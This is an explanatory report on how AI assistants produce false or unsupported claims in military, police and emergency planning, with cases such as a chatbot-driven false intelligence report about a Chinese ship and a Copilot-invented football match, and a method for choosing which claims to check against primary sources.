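# Checking AI-generated claims against primary sources in operational planning

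## AI assistants in planning, and what counts as a false or unsupported claim

Operational planning turns a task and the available information into instructions that other people carry out. An army brigade plans a defence, a police force plans how many officers to post at a football match, and an emergency service plans how to evacuate a town before a river floods it. The finished plan gives each unit its task, place and time. Nearly every line depends on a factual claim, such as how many people live in a street, how much load a bridge can bear, or what the crowd did last year.

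Staff now give part of this work to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that use a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. The assistants search documents, summarise them and write drafts. They also produce statements that are false or that their source documents do not support, and people have acted on some of these. In spring 2026 the US military began making plans in response to a false report of nuclear components aboard a Chinese ship, as Lillis and Cohen reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An English police force also cited a football match that never took place.

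### From incoming information to the order

The US Army's planning method, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. The staff receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action (different ways of doing the job), test them, compare them, obtain the commander's approval of one, and write the order. Police and emergency services use other names for much the same process, in which staff assess incoming information and set out options, someone with authority picks one, and staff turn the choice into an order.

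Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), in *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how their brigade's staff used AI tools in this process during a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Staff fed the order from the division, the headquarters above the brigade, into a tool that extracted limits, command relationships, deadlines, and stated and implied tasks. Officers then checked and interpreted the result. Within an hour of receiving the order, the brigade had sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. A second tool organized the contents of the documents for mission analysis, so the operations officer came to the briefing with a structured draft instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Officers still decided which tasks were essential, which assumptions to make and which risks mattered.

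The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander built the courses of action by hand at the map, without the AI tools, and the three authors call this the most important finding of the exercise. An officer named Bell, whose unit trained at Fort Polk in April 2026, similarly told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI was poor at developing courses of action, though it could help test them and get orders out faster. Others in the Army are trying to make AI more useful for developing them. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental program that supports this step and aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

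The commander still approved and signed the orders, decided what risk to accept and held the authority to fire. To draft an order, the plans officer put on a headset twelve hours into the planning cycle and talked through the operation for twenty minutes. Intelligence and fire support officers added detail, and a transcription tool recorded every word. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft in the Army's format. The brigade produced three complete orders in the exercise, each in roughly 23 hours.

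At Fort Polk, the tools summarised at the start of the sequence and drafted at the end. An error in an early summary is harder to see than one in the final draft, because officers are about to read the draft closely, whereas people have already reasoned from the summary by the time the order exists.

### The scale of use

The best public figures on use are for GenAI.mil, the portal through which the US Defense Department has offered commercial AI assistants to its service members, civilian staff and contractors since December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first available, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

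On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also quotes Mazol as saying the models will go onto the secret and top-secret networks.

These figures are hard to reconcile with others. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same total at the start of July, so Mazol's number may have been weeks old when he gave it. On 24 September Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal, so either the total was out of date or the officials were counting different things.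 DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had spoken of 1.5 million people using AI "every day", which is three times Mazol's figure for near-daily use. It seems safe to say that well over half of the workforce has tried the portal and that about half a million people rely on it.

It is unclear how many of them plan operations, because none of these counts separates planners from other staff. Much of the use is probably routine office work. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with the work at OpenAI, who said that most military work is unclassified paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

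### How an assistant produces a statement

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. Given a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It keeps no file of the documents it was trained on and no record of which documents influenced which sentence.

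If a planner asks a model for the weight limit of a bridge without attaching any documents, the model produces the most plausible continuation of the text. Its answer is likely to be right if the limit appeared often in the training text. If the limit never appeared there, the model can still produce a number, in the same unit and with equally confident wording. Models can also answer that they do not know, but the procedure does not require them to, and common training methods reward guessing.

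In retrieval, an assistant searches documents and gives the model passages from them to use as it writes. In a common design, the software cuts a collection of documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the planner's request into numbers in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the request. The model still predicts its answer word by word, but the passages are now part of the text it is continuing, so the answer tends to follow them. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists retrieval from users' own documents among the portal's functions, along with web search. In June 2026, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) announced the transfer to the portal of a search tool that covers more than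 50,000 defence policy documents.

Retrieval helps a checker mainly by providing a source to open, but it does not make the answer true. The search can miss the right passage or return a superseded edition, and the model can misstate a clear passage. Where no passage covers the point, the model can fill the gap from its training without any sign to the reader. A citation at the end of a sentence does not prove that the source supports it, because in some systems the model generates the citation in the same way as the rest of the text.

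Fluent text is not evidence that a claim has a source. A model learned to write smooth, well-formatted prose from many examples, and it writes that way whether or not a document supports a particular sentence. Readers are used to human colleagues, for whom exact detail in the correct format usually means that somebody looked something up.

The drafts at Fort Polk show how badly that rule can fail. They contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map by which units coordinate their movement) and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. They also gave control measures (the lines, points and areas used to coordinate units) plausible-sounding names that were not in the original order. Lajeunesse and colleagues write that section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated. The article is good evidence that such errors occur in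 real staff work, but it doesn't show how often, because it gives no count of drafts or errors and cannot include errors that everyone missed.

### Kinds of error

Researchers call most of these errors hallucinations. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, sort them by whether the answer conflicts with the user's request, the surrounding text, or the facts. They examined 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two answers, and found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). Of these, 157 conflicted with the facts. The models in those conversations are long obsolete, so the rate is of historical interest only. The paper's result on annotator agreement is more relevant today. Three trained annotators labelled the same 200 conversations and agreed only moderately on whether an answer contained a hallucination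 (Fleiss's kappa of 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A staff officer ordered to "look for hallucinations" therefore has an ill-defined job, and narrower terms would make it clearer.

A claim is a statement in a plan or report that can be true or false and that someone can check separately. A sentence often contains several. "The 42 residents of Weir House will leave by Mill Bridge, which can carry buses" contains an instruction and two claims, one about the residents and one about the bridge. A checker needs a different record for each claim.

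A primary source is the original record of a fact, such as a manifest, an order, a fixture list, a regulation or a witness's account. A summary or copy is not a primary source, however official it looks. Whether a document is a primary source also depends on the fact being checked. A division's order is the primary source for what the division ordered, but for the enemy's position it is only a report of someone else's report. An assistant's answer is a primary source only for what the assistant wrote.

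A county's emergency staff might use an assistant to draft an evacuation plan for a river town. The draft might include the sentence "In the 2019 exercise, 400 residents crossed Mill Bridge in two hours," when the county held no exercise that year. This is a fabricated claim, one whose event, document or quotation does not exist. The invented control measures at Fort Polk are another example. Fabrication can take a long time to establish because the checker can never be quite sure of having looked everywhere.

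The draft also gives the bridge's weight limit as 18 tonnes and cites the highways department's inspection report. That report exists, but it deals with rust and contains no weight limit, so the claim is unsupported. The limit may still be 18 tonnes, and the checker's next step is to find a record that states it.

Some unsupported claims pass a quick check because each detail in them comes from a real source. One incident report in the county's files records that the 2014 flood closed Mill Bridge for three days. Another records that the 2021 flood cut off power to Weir House, a care home. The assistant's draft combines the two: "The 2021 flood closed Mill Bridge for three days and cut off power to Weir House." A checker who searches the files for "three days" will find the phrase and may stop there, without noticing that it refers to the 2014 flood.

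An outdated claim can be wrong even though its cited source supports it. The draft says Weir House has 42 residents, which matches the March register, but by September there are 61. A checker who only compares the claim with its source will approve it, and the plan will be 19 seats short. The figure of 1.7 million GenAI.mil users may be a real example, correct in July but still being repeated in late September.

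The last kind of unsupported claim is an inference stated as fact. For example, a bus depot's fleet list has six vehicles on it, and the draft reads "Six buses are available on the night." That is a reasonable guess, but two of the buses may be in the workshop, and the drivers may live across the river and be unable to reach the depot. Planners cannot work without inferences, but labelling them as assumptions lets others know to check them, in this case by telephoning the depot.

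### Why plans are a special case

Plans are more exposed to false statements than essays or business reports are, because a plan is rarely a single document. A brigade takes facts from the division's order, and the battalions take them from the brigade's. Within one headquarters, the same facts appear in the timeline, the task list, the rehearsal materials and the synchronisation matrix, a table of what each unit does and when. Lajeunesse and colleagues describe how each refinement carries through all of these products, and they valued AI for keeping them aligned. AI used this way will also copy a wrong weight limit consistently into every annex.

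Claims lose their sources as they pass from one document to the next. Suppose a caretaker tells a council officer by telephone in March that a home has 42 residents. The officer's note records who gave the number and when, the summary of the note includes only the number, and the order based on the summary presents it as fact. A battalion officer reading the order has no reason to suspect that the number came from a remark on the telephone. People copied claims this way long before AI, but an AI assistant can summarise a summary in seconds and may add errors of its own.

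Time for checking is also limited, because Army staffs work to a rule that reserves two thirds of the available planning time for subordinate units. Headquarters has the remaining third for all its work, including checking. Faster drafting can free some of that time, and the Fort Polk officers argue that their staff gained hours to think. But it also means an unchecked draft can reach the battalions sooner, and once units have moved, correcting the document no longer undoes the error.

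People in a hurry are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an apparent case from a planning game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running the model GPT-4o on a classified network, for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The team discovered the flaw half an hour into play, and even then one member deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it comes from a single team using a model that newer ones have since surpassed. One game also cannot show whether the team would have held just as firmly to a flawed plan from a colleague.

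## Three cases of wrong information reaching an operation

The errors at Fort Polk and in the War College game affected only exercises. In 2025 and 2026, wrong information also reached three real operations: a planned boarding of a Chinese ship, the policing of a football match in Birmingham, and a missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. An AI assistant produced false statements in the first two. Investigators reportedly found failures behind the Minab strike that could have happened without AI, so that case helps distinguish the assistants' faults from older faults in how organisations keep and share records.

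### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The only public source is a CNN story by Lillis and Cohen, published on 18 September and based on the accounts of four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

*AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), Ynet's summary of the CNN story, reports that the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and returned a wrong answer about the cargo. CNN could not establish whether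 the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior US official said that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. This second step may have done more damage than the first, because officers have some reason to doubt a chatbot's answer but will assume that a special operations analyst who sends a properly formatted report has read the evidence.

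Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air.

The CNN reporters describe the discovery of the error in a single sentence, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces. Officials "dug deeper into the report" only just before the planned operation, and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on the ship. Later accounts differ on what the officials examined. Schuler has them looking at "the underlying intelligence", while The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* has them examining the analyst's report. The difference matters to a checker because close reading of a report can suggest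 that AI wrote it, but somebody presumably had to go back to the manifest or other evidence about the ship to learn that the chatbot had the cargo wrong. CNN's wording leaves open who did that, what they consulted and what made them suspicious, so outsiders can't tell whether a routine review caught the error or one officer happened to ask a good question.

The manifest is the obvious primary source here, and it would have shown whether the ship had declared anything that fits a weapons programme. But people who smuggle nuclear parts do not list them, so the manifest would not have proved what was in the hold. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Still, the case for boarding depended on what the evidence showed, and anyone with access to the manifest and the intercepts could have checked that from a desk.

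The analyst was best placed to check the chatbot's claim against the manifest intelligence, having had it to hand when questioning the chatbot. The check may have been difficult, because a manifest can describe a part in ordinary trade terms, and it can take a specialist to tell whether a pump or alloy has a use in a weapons programme. The Pacific command could also have compared the finished report with the information it had supplied, and any recipient could have asked for the sources before sending up aircraft.

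Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official did reply to the Spanish agency Europa Press on the day of the story, neither confirming nor denying what CNN reported. In *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), the official says the department is committed to rigorously verifying all intelligence and responsibly integrating new technology. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports, alleged operational plans or current analysis, citing operational security and internal policy.

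Outlets in the United States, Israel, Spain and Singapore repeated the story within days, but they all took it from CNN. Counting them as separate confirmations would be circular confirmation, in which sources appear to agree because they all repeat the same unverified statement. Four people support the story, and it is not public whether each had first-hand knowledge of the episode.

According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets. Schuler adds that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. If that is right, the analyst may not have broken any rule.

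In response, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations of both the ship incident and the Minab strike. They want inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US departments, to have unrestricted access and to find out whether other serious failures have gone undisclosed. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" in intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed, whereas Ynet describes that command only as the origin of the manifest information. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

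### West Midlands Police and the Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv at home on 6 November 2025. Before such a match, the police brief the city's safety advisory group, a body under Birmingham City Council that advises on safety at sports grounds. On 16 October, the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting club's fans no tickets, which is rare in England.

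The Home Secretary asked the inspectorate of constabulary to examine the evidence behind this advice. Its chief inspector, Cooke (2026), gave his preliminary views on 14 January in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. By then his team had collected about 200 documents, carried out 20 interviews and watched recordings of the meetings. That is far better evidence than exists for the ship, although Cooke warns that his views may change as more information arrives.

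Parliament's Home Affairs Committee held a separate inquiry and accepts in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that the match carried a real risk. In early September the police had received high-confidence intelligence of local tension, including a call among some communities in Birmingham to "arm themselves". Even so, the police at first planned for the away fans to attend. The "tipping point" was their assessment of the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax. The plan for the Birmingham match, which involved thousands of people, therefore came to depend on factual claims about what had happened over one or a few nights in another country.

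The police gathered and passed on those claims over about three weeks. On 1 October a West Midlands officer spoke to Dutch commanders by video link. Nobody recorded the meeting. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

British police put a gold commander in charge of strategy for an event, a silver commander in charge of the plan, and bronze commanders in charge of its parts. The silver commander gave the safety advisory group an oral briefing on 7 October, and Cooke found nothing materially wrong with it. On 10 October the gold commander sent the group's chair a letter containing inaccurate statements. Other officers gave a second oral briefing on 16 October without repeating the inaccuracies, and the group confirmed its advice to exclude the fans. After heavy public criticism,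 the chair asked the police to set out their information and intelligence in writing for a further meeting on 24 October, and wanted it to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

The silver commander wrote this report, which contained much more material than the oral briefings. It gave Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the UK as a Europa Conference League group-stage game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

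This was a fabricated claim, as defined earlier, and an unusually easy one to check. West Ham's results for that month would have settled it in minutes, as would a call to the Metropolitan Police, who would have policed a match at the club's London ground. The group cannot have relied on the claim on 16 October, because its members first received it eight days later, when the chair was promising "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". However, Cooke writes that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they settled on their recommendation. It is not clear whether the invented match was already one of those inaccuracies.

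The inspectors listed seven other inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, all about Amsterdam.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | West Midlands records gave about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 as the number in Paris for an Israel national team match |
| Over 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The police merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
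| 500 to 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals. Muslim residential areas are mostly outside the city centre, where no significant disorder occurred |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police described one flag, and official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver. People also damaged other taxis and some scooters |
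| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The gold commander's letter of 10 October added that fans had set fire to Palestinian flags. The inspectors learned of only one report, of one person trying to burn a flag.

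Most of these claims distort something real. The figure of 5,000 officers is a real number attached to the wrong city, much like the three-day closure of Mill Bridge in the earlier example. The river claim reverses the victim and the attackers. Others turn one real incident into several, so a quick search of the files could have seemed to confirm them.

The police could have made several of these corrections from their own files. Their records of the Dutch briefing gave the lower number of officers, and they had already assessed the official Dutch reports, which cover both the fan in the canal and the officer's hearing loss. Some numbers are still unsettled. The Dutch commanders' figure of 1,200 officers does not match the 2,000 in the West Midlands records, and the original notes that might explain the gap no longer exist. The Home Affairs Committee counts two incidents in which people tore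 down a flag. A careful author would have given a range or named the record behind the number.

It is uncertain how many of the errors came from AI. The inspectorate's letter links only the West Ham match to an AI assistant, Microsoft Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee cites confidential evidence that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam also originated from a Copilot query, but it does not identify those claims. Officers had attributed the Amsterdam claims to the Dutch police, so if the committee is right, some of that information actually came from Copilot. The rest may have come from misunderstandings on the video call or from careless writing.

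Cooke attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits a view one already holds. All seven errors in the table make the disorder look worse, or put more of the blame on the Maccabi fans, than the evidence supported. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation. Confirmation bias also applies to AI output. People check statements that surprise them, so they are less likely to check an assistant's false statement when it agrees with the draft.

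The force had specialists who might have caught the errors, but they had little involvement in the report. Not all of its information passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the intelligence bronze commander took no part in preparing it. Cooke concludes that the force therefore did not properly validate all the material it relied on. The MPs write that the police "failed to do even basic due diligence". Outside review did not catch the invented match, because the UK Football Policing Unit's peer review is dated 21 October, three days before the group received the report.

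The force kept repeating the claims after that. One officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the silver commander's report. On 21 November an assistant chief constable wrote to the committee that 500 to 600 fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the MPs that Maccabi fans attack members of the community rather than rival fans, a claim that also appears in the report of 24 October. By then nobody hearing the claim could tell whether it had come from a Dutch officer, an official report or Copilot.

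Nothing stopped the errors before the match. Somebody leaked the written report, and *The Sunday Times* obtained a copy of a document by the silver commander. Its journalists asked the Dutch police, who were supposed to have supplied the facts, about the details, as the force should have done. The newspaper published its story in late November, more than two weeks after the match. Cooke fairly notes that the report drew on several sources besides the video call, so it is unsurprising that the Dutch police did not recognise all of it.

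On 1 December Guildford told the committee that the decision came from "a very careful assessment". He said he had no concern about the integrity of the officer who had spoken to the Dutch police, and suggested that politicians had pressed the Dutch to change their account. He also told the inspectors, and then the committee on 6 January 2026, that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee from the force told the inspectors "in clear terms" that the West Ham match had come from a Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination".

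This conflict does not prove that Guildford knew the denial was wrong. A chief constable may not know which search tool a junior colleague used, and the colleague may not think of it as AI. A copy of the query filed with the report would have shown from the first day which tool was used. By February the Home Affairs Committee treated the matter as settled and wrote that the police had relied on information that included false statements generated by AI.

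The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, announced an independent investigation on 19 January 2026. The investigation was still under way when the MPs published their report on 22 February. Guildford had left the post by then. The acting chief constable, Scott Green, acknowledged that the force's approach had damaged its relationship with the Jewish community, and met members of that community to apologise. The force had consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban, and an assistant chief constable apologised to the MPs for indicating otherwise.

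### The Minab school strike

In late February 2026, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab. An estimated 120 children died, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, puts the total death toll above 150.

The false claim in this case was in the target data. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that nobody had updated to show the school. A *Los Angeles Times* report, summarised by The Decoder, says investigators found that an intelligence analyst had written a note about the school, but the people handling the target had missed it and the systems involved did not exchange information. The military thus aimed the missile using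 obsolete information, although another of its systems held the correct information.

This is an outdated claim, like the number of residents at Weir House, and comparing the coordinates with the agency's record would not have exposed it. To catch the error, a checker had to ask whether newer information existed and have a way to find it. A recent image of the site might have been enough. Reading the analyst's note would have been quicker, if it had been attached to the target.

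It is not public who could have made that check, or whether anyone tried. Military Times describes the central question as whether a human verified the target, and reports that those asking were still waiting for an official explanation. The pace of the campaign left little time for checking. Citing *The Washington Post*, Military Times reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. That is about one target every minute and a half. This rate exaggerates the pressure on any one checker, since many people work at once and a military can prepare a list of targets long before a war. But an older list is also more likely to contain outdated information.

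Critics blamed AI within days, partly because US forces were reportedly using it on a large scale to select targets for the first time. Albergotti reported on 18 March that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans instead. In September the three senators again pointed to AI, citing public reports that an "AI-targeting platform" had relied on outdated geographical data. Both accounts could be partly true, because software can process a record that people failed to update. But the two central failures that investigators reportedly found, a missed note and unconnected systems, can occur without AI. These findings come from press accounts of an investigation, and a full official report could still change them.

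AI might even have helped, because a search across both systems could have shown the analyst's note to the people preparing the strike. The Decoder notes that the military expects AI to close the gaps that the investigation exposed. The Chinese ship case is a reason not to expect too much, because the chatbot searched open and classified sources together and still got the cargo wrong.

### The cases compared

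In each case the organisation already held information that could have exposed at least part of the error before anyone acted.

| | Chinese ship | West Midlands Police | Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme | Maccabi Tel Aviv played West Ham in November 2023, and seven claims about Amsterdam | The target data showed no school at the site |
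| Kind of error | Unsupported, on CNN's account | Fabricated (the match) and unsupported (Amsterdam) | Outdated |
| Record that could have settled it | The manifest and the intercepted signals | West Ham's results, the official Dutch reports and the force's own records | A recent image, with the analyst's note as a pointer |
| Who could have looked | The analyst, the Pacific command, or officers who received the report | The silver commander, the intelligence bronze commander, or members of the safety advisory group | Staff who maintained the target data or approved the strike |
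| What exposed the error | Officials examined the report just before the boarding | Journalists questioned the Dutch police after the match | Investigators examined the strike afterwards |
| Part played by AI | A chatbot misidentified the cargo, and AI formatted the report | Copilot produced the match and, according to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the Amsterdam claims | Disputed. The reported central failures do not require AI |
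| Reply from those criticised | The Pentagon stressed rigorous verification and declined to discuss the case | The chief constable denied that the force had used AI, and his acting successor later apologised to the Jewish community | Military Times found no official explanation |
| Strength of the evidence | Four unnamed sources, through one news organisation | Published findings from the inspectorate and Parliament, partly based on confidential evidence | Press accounts of an investigation |

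## Choosing which claims to check and tracing them to their sources

A staff officer with a finished draft rarely has time to open every record behind it. Checking forty claims at 15 minutes each would take one person ten hours, and the brigade at Fort Polk took only about 23 hours to produce a whole order. The officer therefore has to choose which claims to check, and then compare each one closely with its source. West Midlands Police sent out a report that contradicted official Dutch reports it already had on file.

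### Listing the claims

The checker starts with a claim register, a table with one row for each claim and columns for its source, the check made, the result and the checker's name. The checker copies each claim word for word from the draft, since someone paraphrasing a claim can correct a mistake without noticing it. If the same claim appears in the timeline and two annexes, it gets one row that lists all three places, so that any correction can be made in each. Software can split a draft into claims, but a page of a plan is short enough to split by hand.

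Claims from the same sentence need separate rows, because a source that supports half of the sentence can make all of it look sound. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with clinical claims that models had to back with word-for-word quotations. For most models, the quotations supported at least part of nearly every claim that had one. They fully supported only 33.8% to 79.0% of these claims, depending on the model. In one common pattern, the quotation supported some of a claim's statements and the model had added the rest.

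Instructions contain claims too. "When the gauge at Mill Bridge reads 3.8 metres, the duty officer will order the evacuation" assumes that the bridge has a gauge and that somebody can read it at night. Attributions also need their own rows. "The fire service confirms that the bridge is open" contains two claims, one about the bridge and one about the fire service, and either can be false on its own.

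### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check exposes an error if there is one, L is the loss if the error reaches the operation, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would catch the error nine times in ten, the error would waste 200 staff-hours, and the check takes 15 minutes. The expected saving, p × d × L, is 0.02 × 0.9 × 200 = 3.6 staff-hours, about fourteen times the 0.25 staff-hours spent checking.

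Nobody knows p to the nearest percentage point, but even a bad guess often leads to the right decision about whether to check. If the true chance of error in this example were 0.2%, the check would still save 0.36 staff-hours on average and take only 0.25. The size of the loss matters just as much. If p is 2%, the same 15-minute check is not worthwhile when the loss is below about 14 staff-hours.

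When there isn't time for every worthwhile check, the officer should start with those that save the most time per hour of checking. A two-hour check that prevents an expected loss of ten hours is worth making, but eight 15-minute checks like the one above take the same two hours and prevent an expected loss of nearly 29.

The value of d depends on the kind of error as well as on the checker's care. Comparing the number of residents at Weir House with the March register would never reveal people who moved in later, so d is zero for that error. The formula also assumes that staff find the error early enough to prevent the whole loss, and it leaves out false alarms, which take time to clear up.

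Staff-hours are a poor measure of harms such as a resident drowning or a school being bombed, so the sensible rule is to check any claim where an error could kill somebody and use the staff-hours calculation for everything else. If nothing depends on a claim, deleting it takes the least work.

### How often assistants get their sources wrong

A planner can base a first guess at p on published error rates, though none of them comes from operational plans. The largest count of invented sources comes from science, where researchers can look up a title in a database. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before journals accept it, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

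The researchers first searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic references, cleaned up garbled titles and searched again. They looked for the rest in Google Scholar. Even before ChatGPT existed, some references had failed such searches because of typing errors and obscure publications. The researchers used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

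By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The team estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for 2025, assuming the trend continued to December. The method cannot show that AI produced any particular reference, but the excess was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing.

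The fabricated references often appeared only one or two to a paper, among real ones. A checker who finds that the first five sources in a draft exist has therefore learned little about whether the sixth does. Most of the fabricated references also got past human review. An estimated 78.8% passed arXiv's moderation, and 85.3% of those in a group of bioRxiv preprints remained in the versions that journals published.

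*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares this audit with one in *The Lancet* that used a different method on biomedical papers. The *Lancet* team found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Both audits measured finished papers, whose authors had already had a chance to remove fabricated references, so an assistant's raw draft may well contain more. Zhao and colleagues expect higher rates in government reports, which have no comparable index to search. That seems plausible, but they did not measure it.

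Citation errors are different when an assistant can search. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations that AI agents with search tools attached to answers about biomedical research. Only 0.7% led to no paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a real paper that did not support the claim, according to one AI judge, or 10.6% according to another. In one case, an agent gave the efficacy of a covid vaccine roughly correctly but cited a study of eye disease. At these rates, a checker who confirmed only that each source existed would catch about one bad citation in twenty. No medical experts had yet reviewed the judges' verdicts, so the exact share is uncertain, but even by the lower estimate, citations to real papers that did not support the claim were much more common than citations to papers that did not exist.

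*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation immediately after a claim supported it for only 30% to 46% of claims. Other sources that the assistants had cited or found supported some of the rest. Claims that none of these sources supported were less often true, which is a good reason to check such claims early.

The test closest to staff work is one that Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) designed for journalists in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They gathered 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They then put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them. They asked each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which could accept at most 100.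 One researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Faulty answers tended to contain several errors, with an average of four in Gemini's. The tools rarely invented names or numbers, although they did fabricate several quotations. More often they added an unsupported description of a document, such as whom it was written for, or gave an opinion without saying whose it was. For example, they stated as fact a senator's opinion that TikTok was dangerous.

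The sample is small, and newer models have replaced those the team tested in summer 2025, so planners should not put the percentages straight into the formula. The kinds of error the team found are more useful. Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to check interpretation and attribution most closely because names and facts are likely to be right. Planners can also focus on interpretation and attribution, but they need to check names and numbers too, because the drafts at Fort Polk had wrong unit designations and travel times.

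### The limits of a random sample

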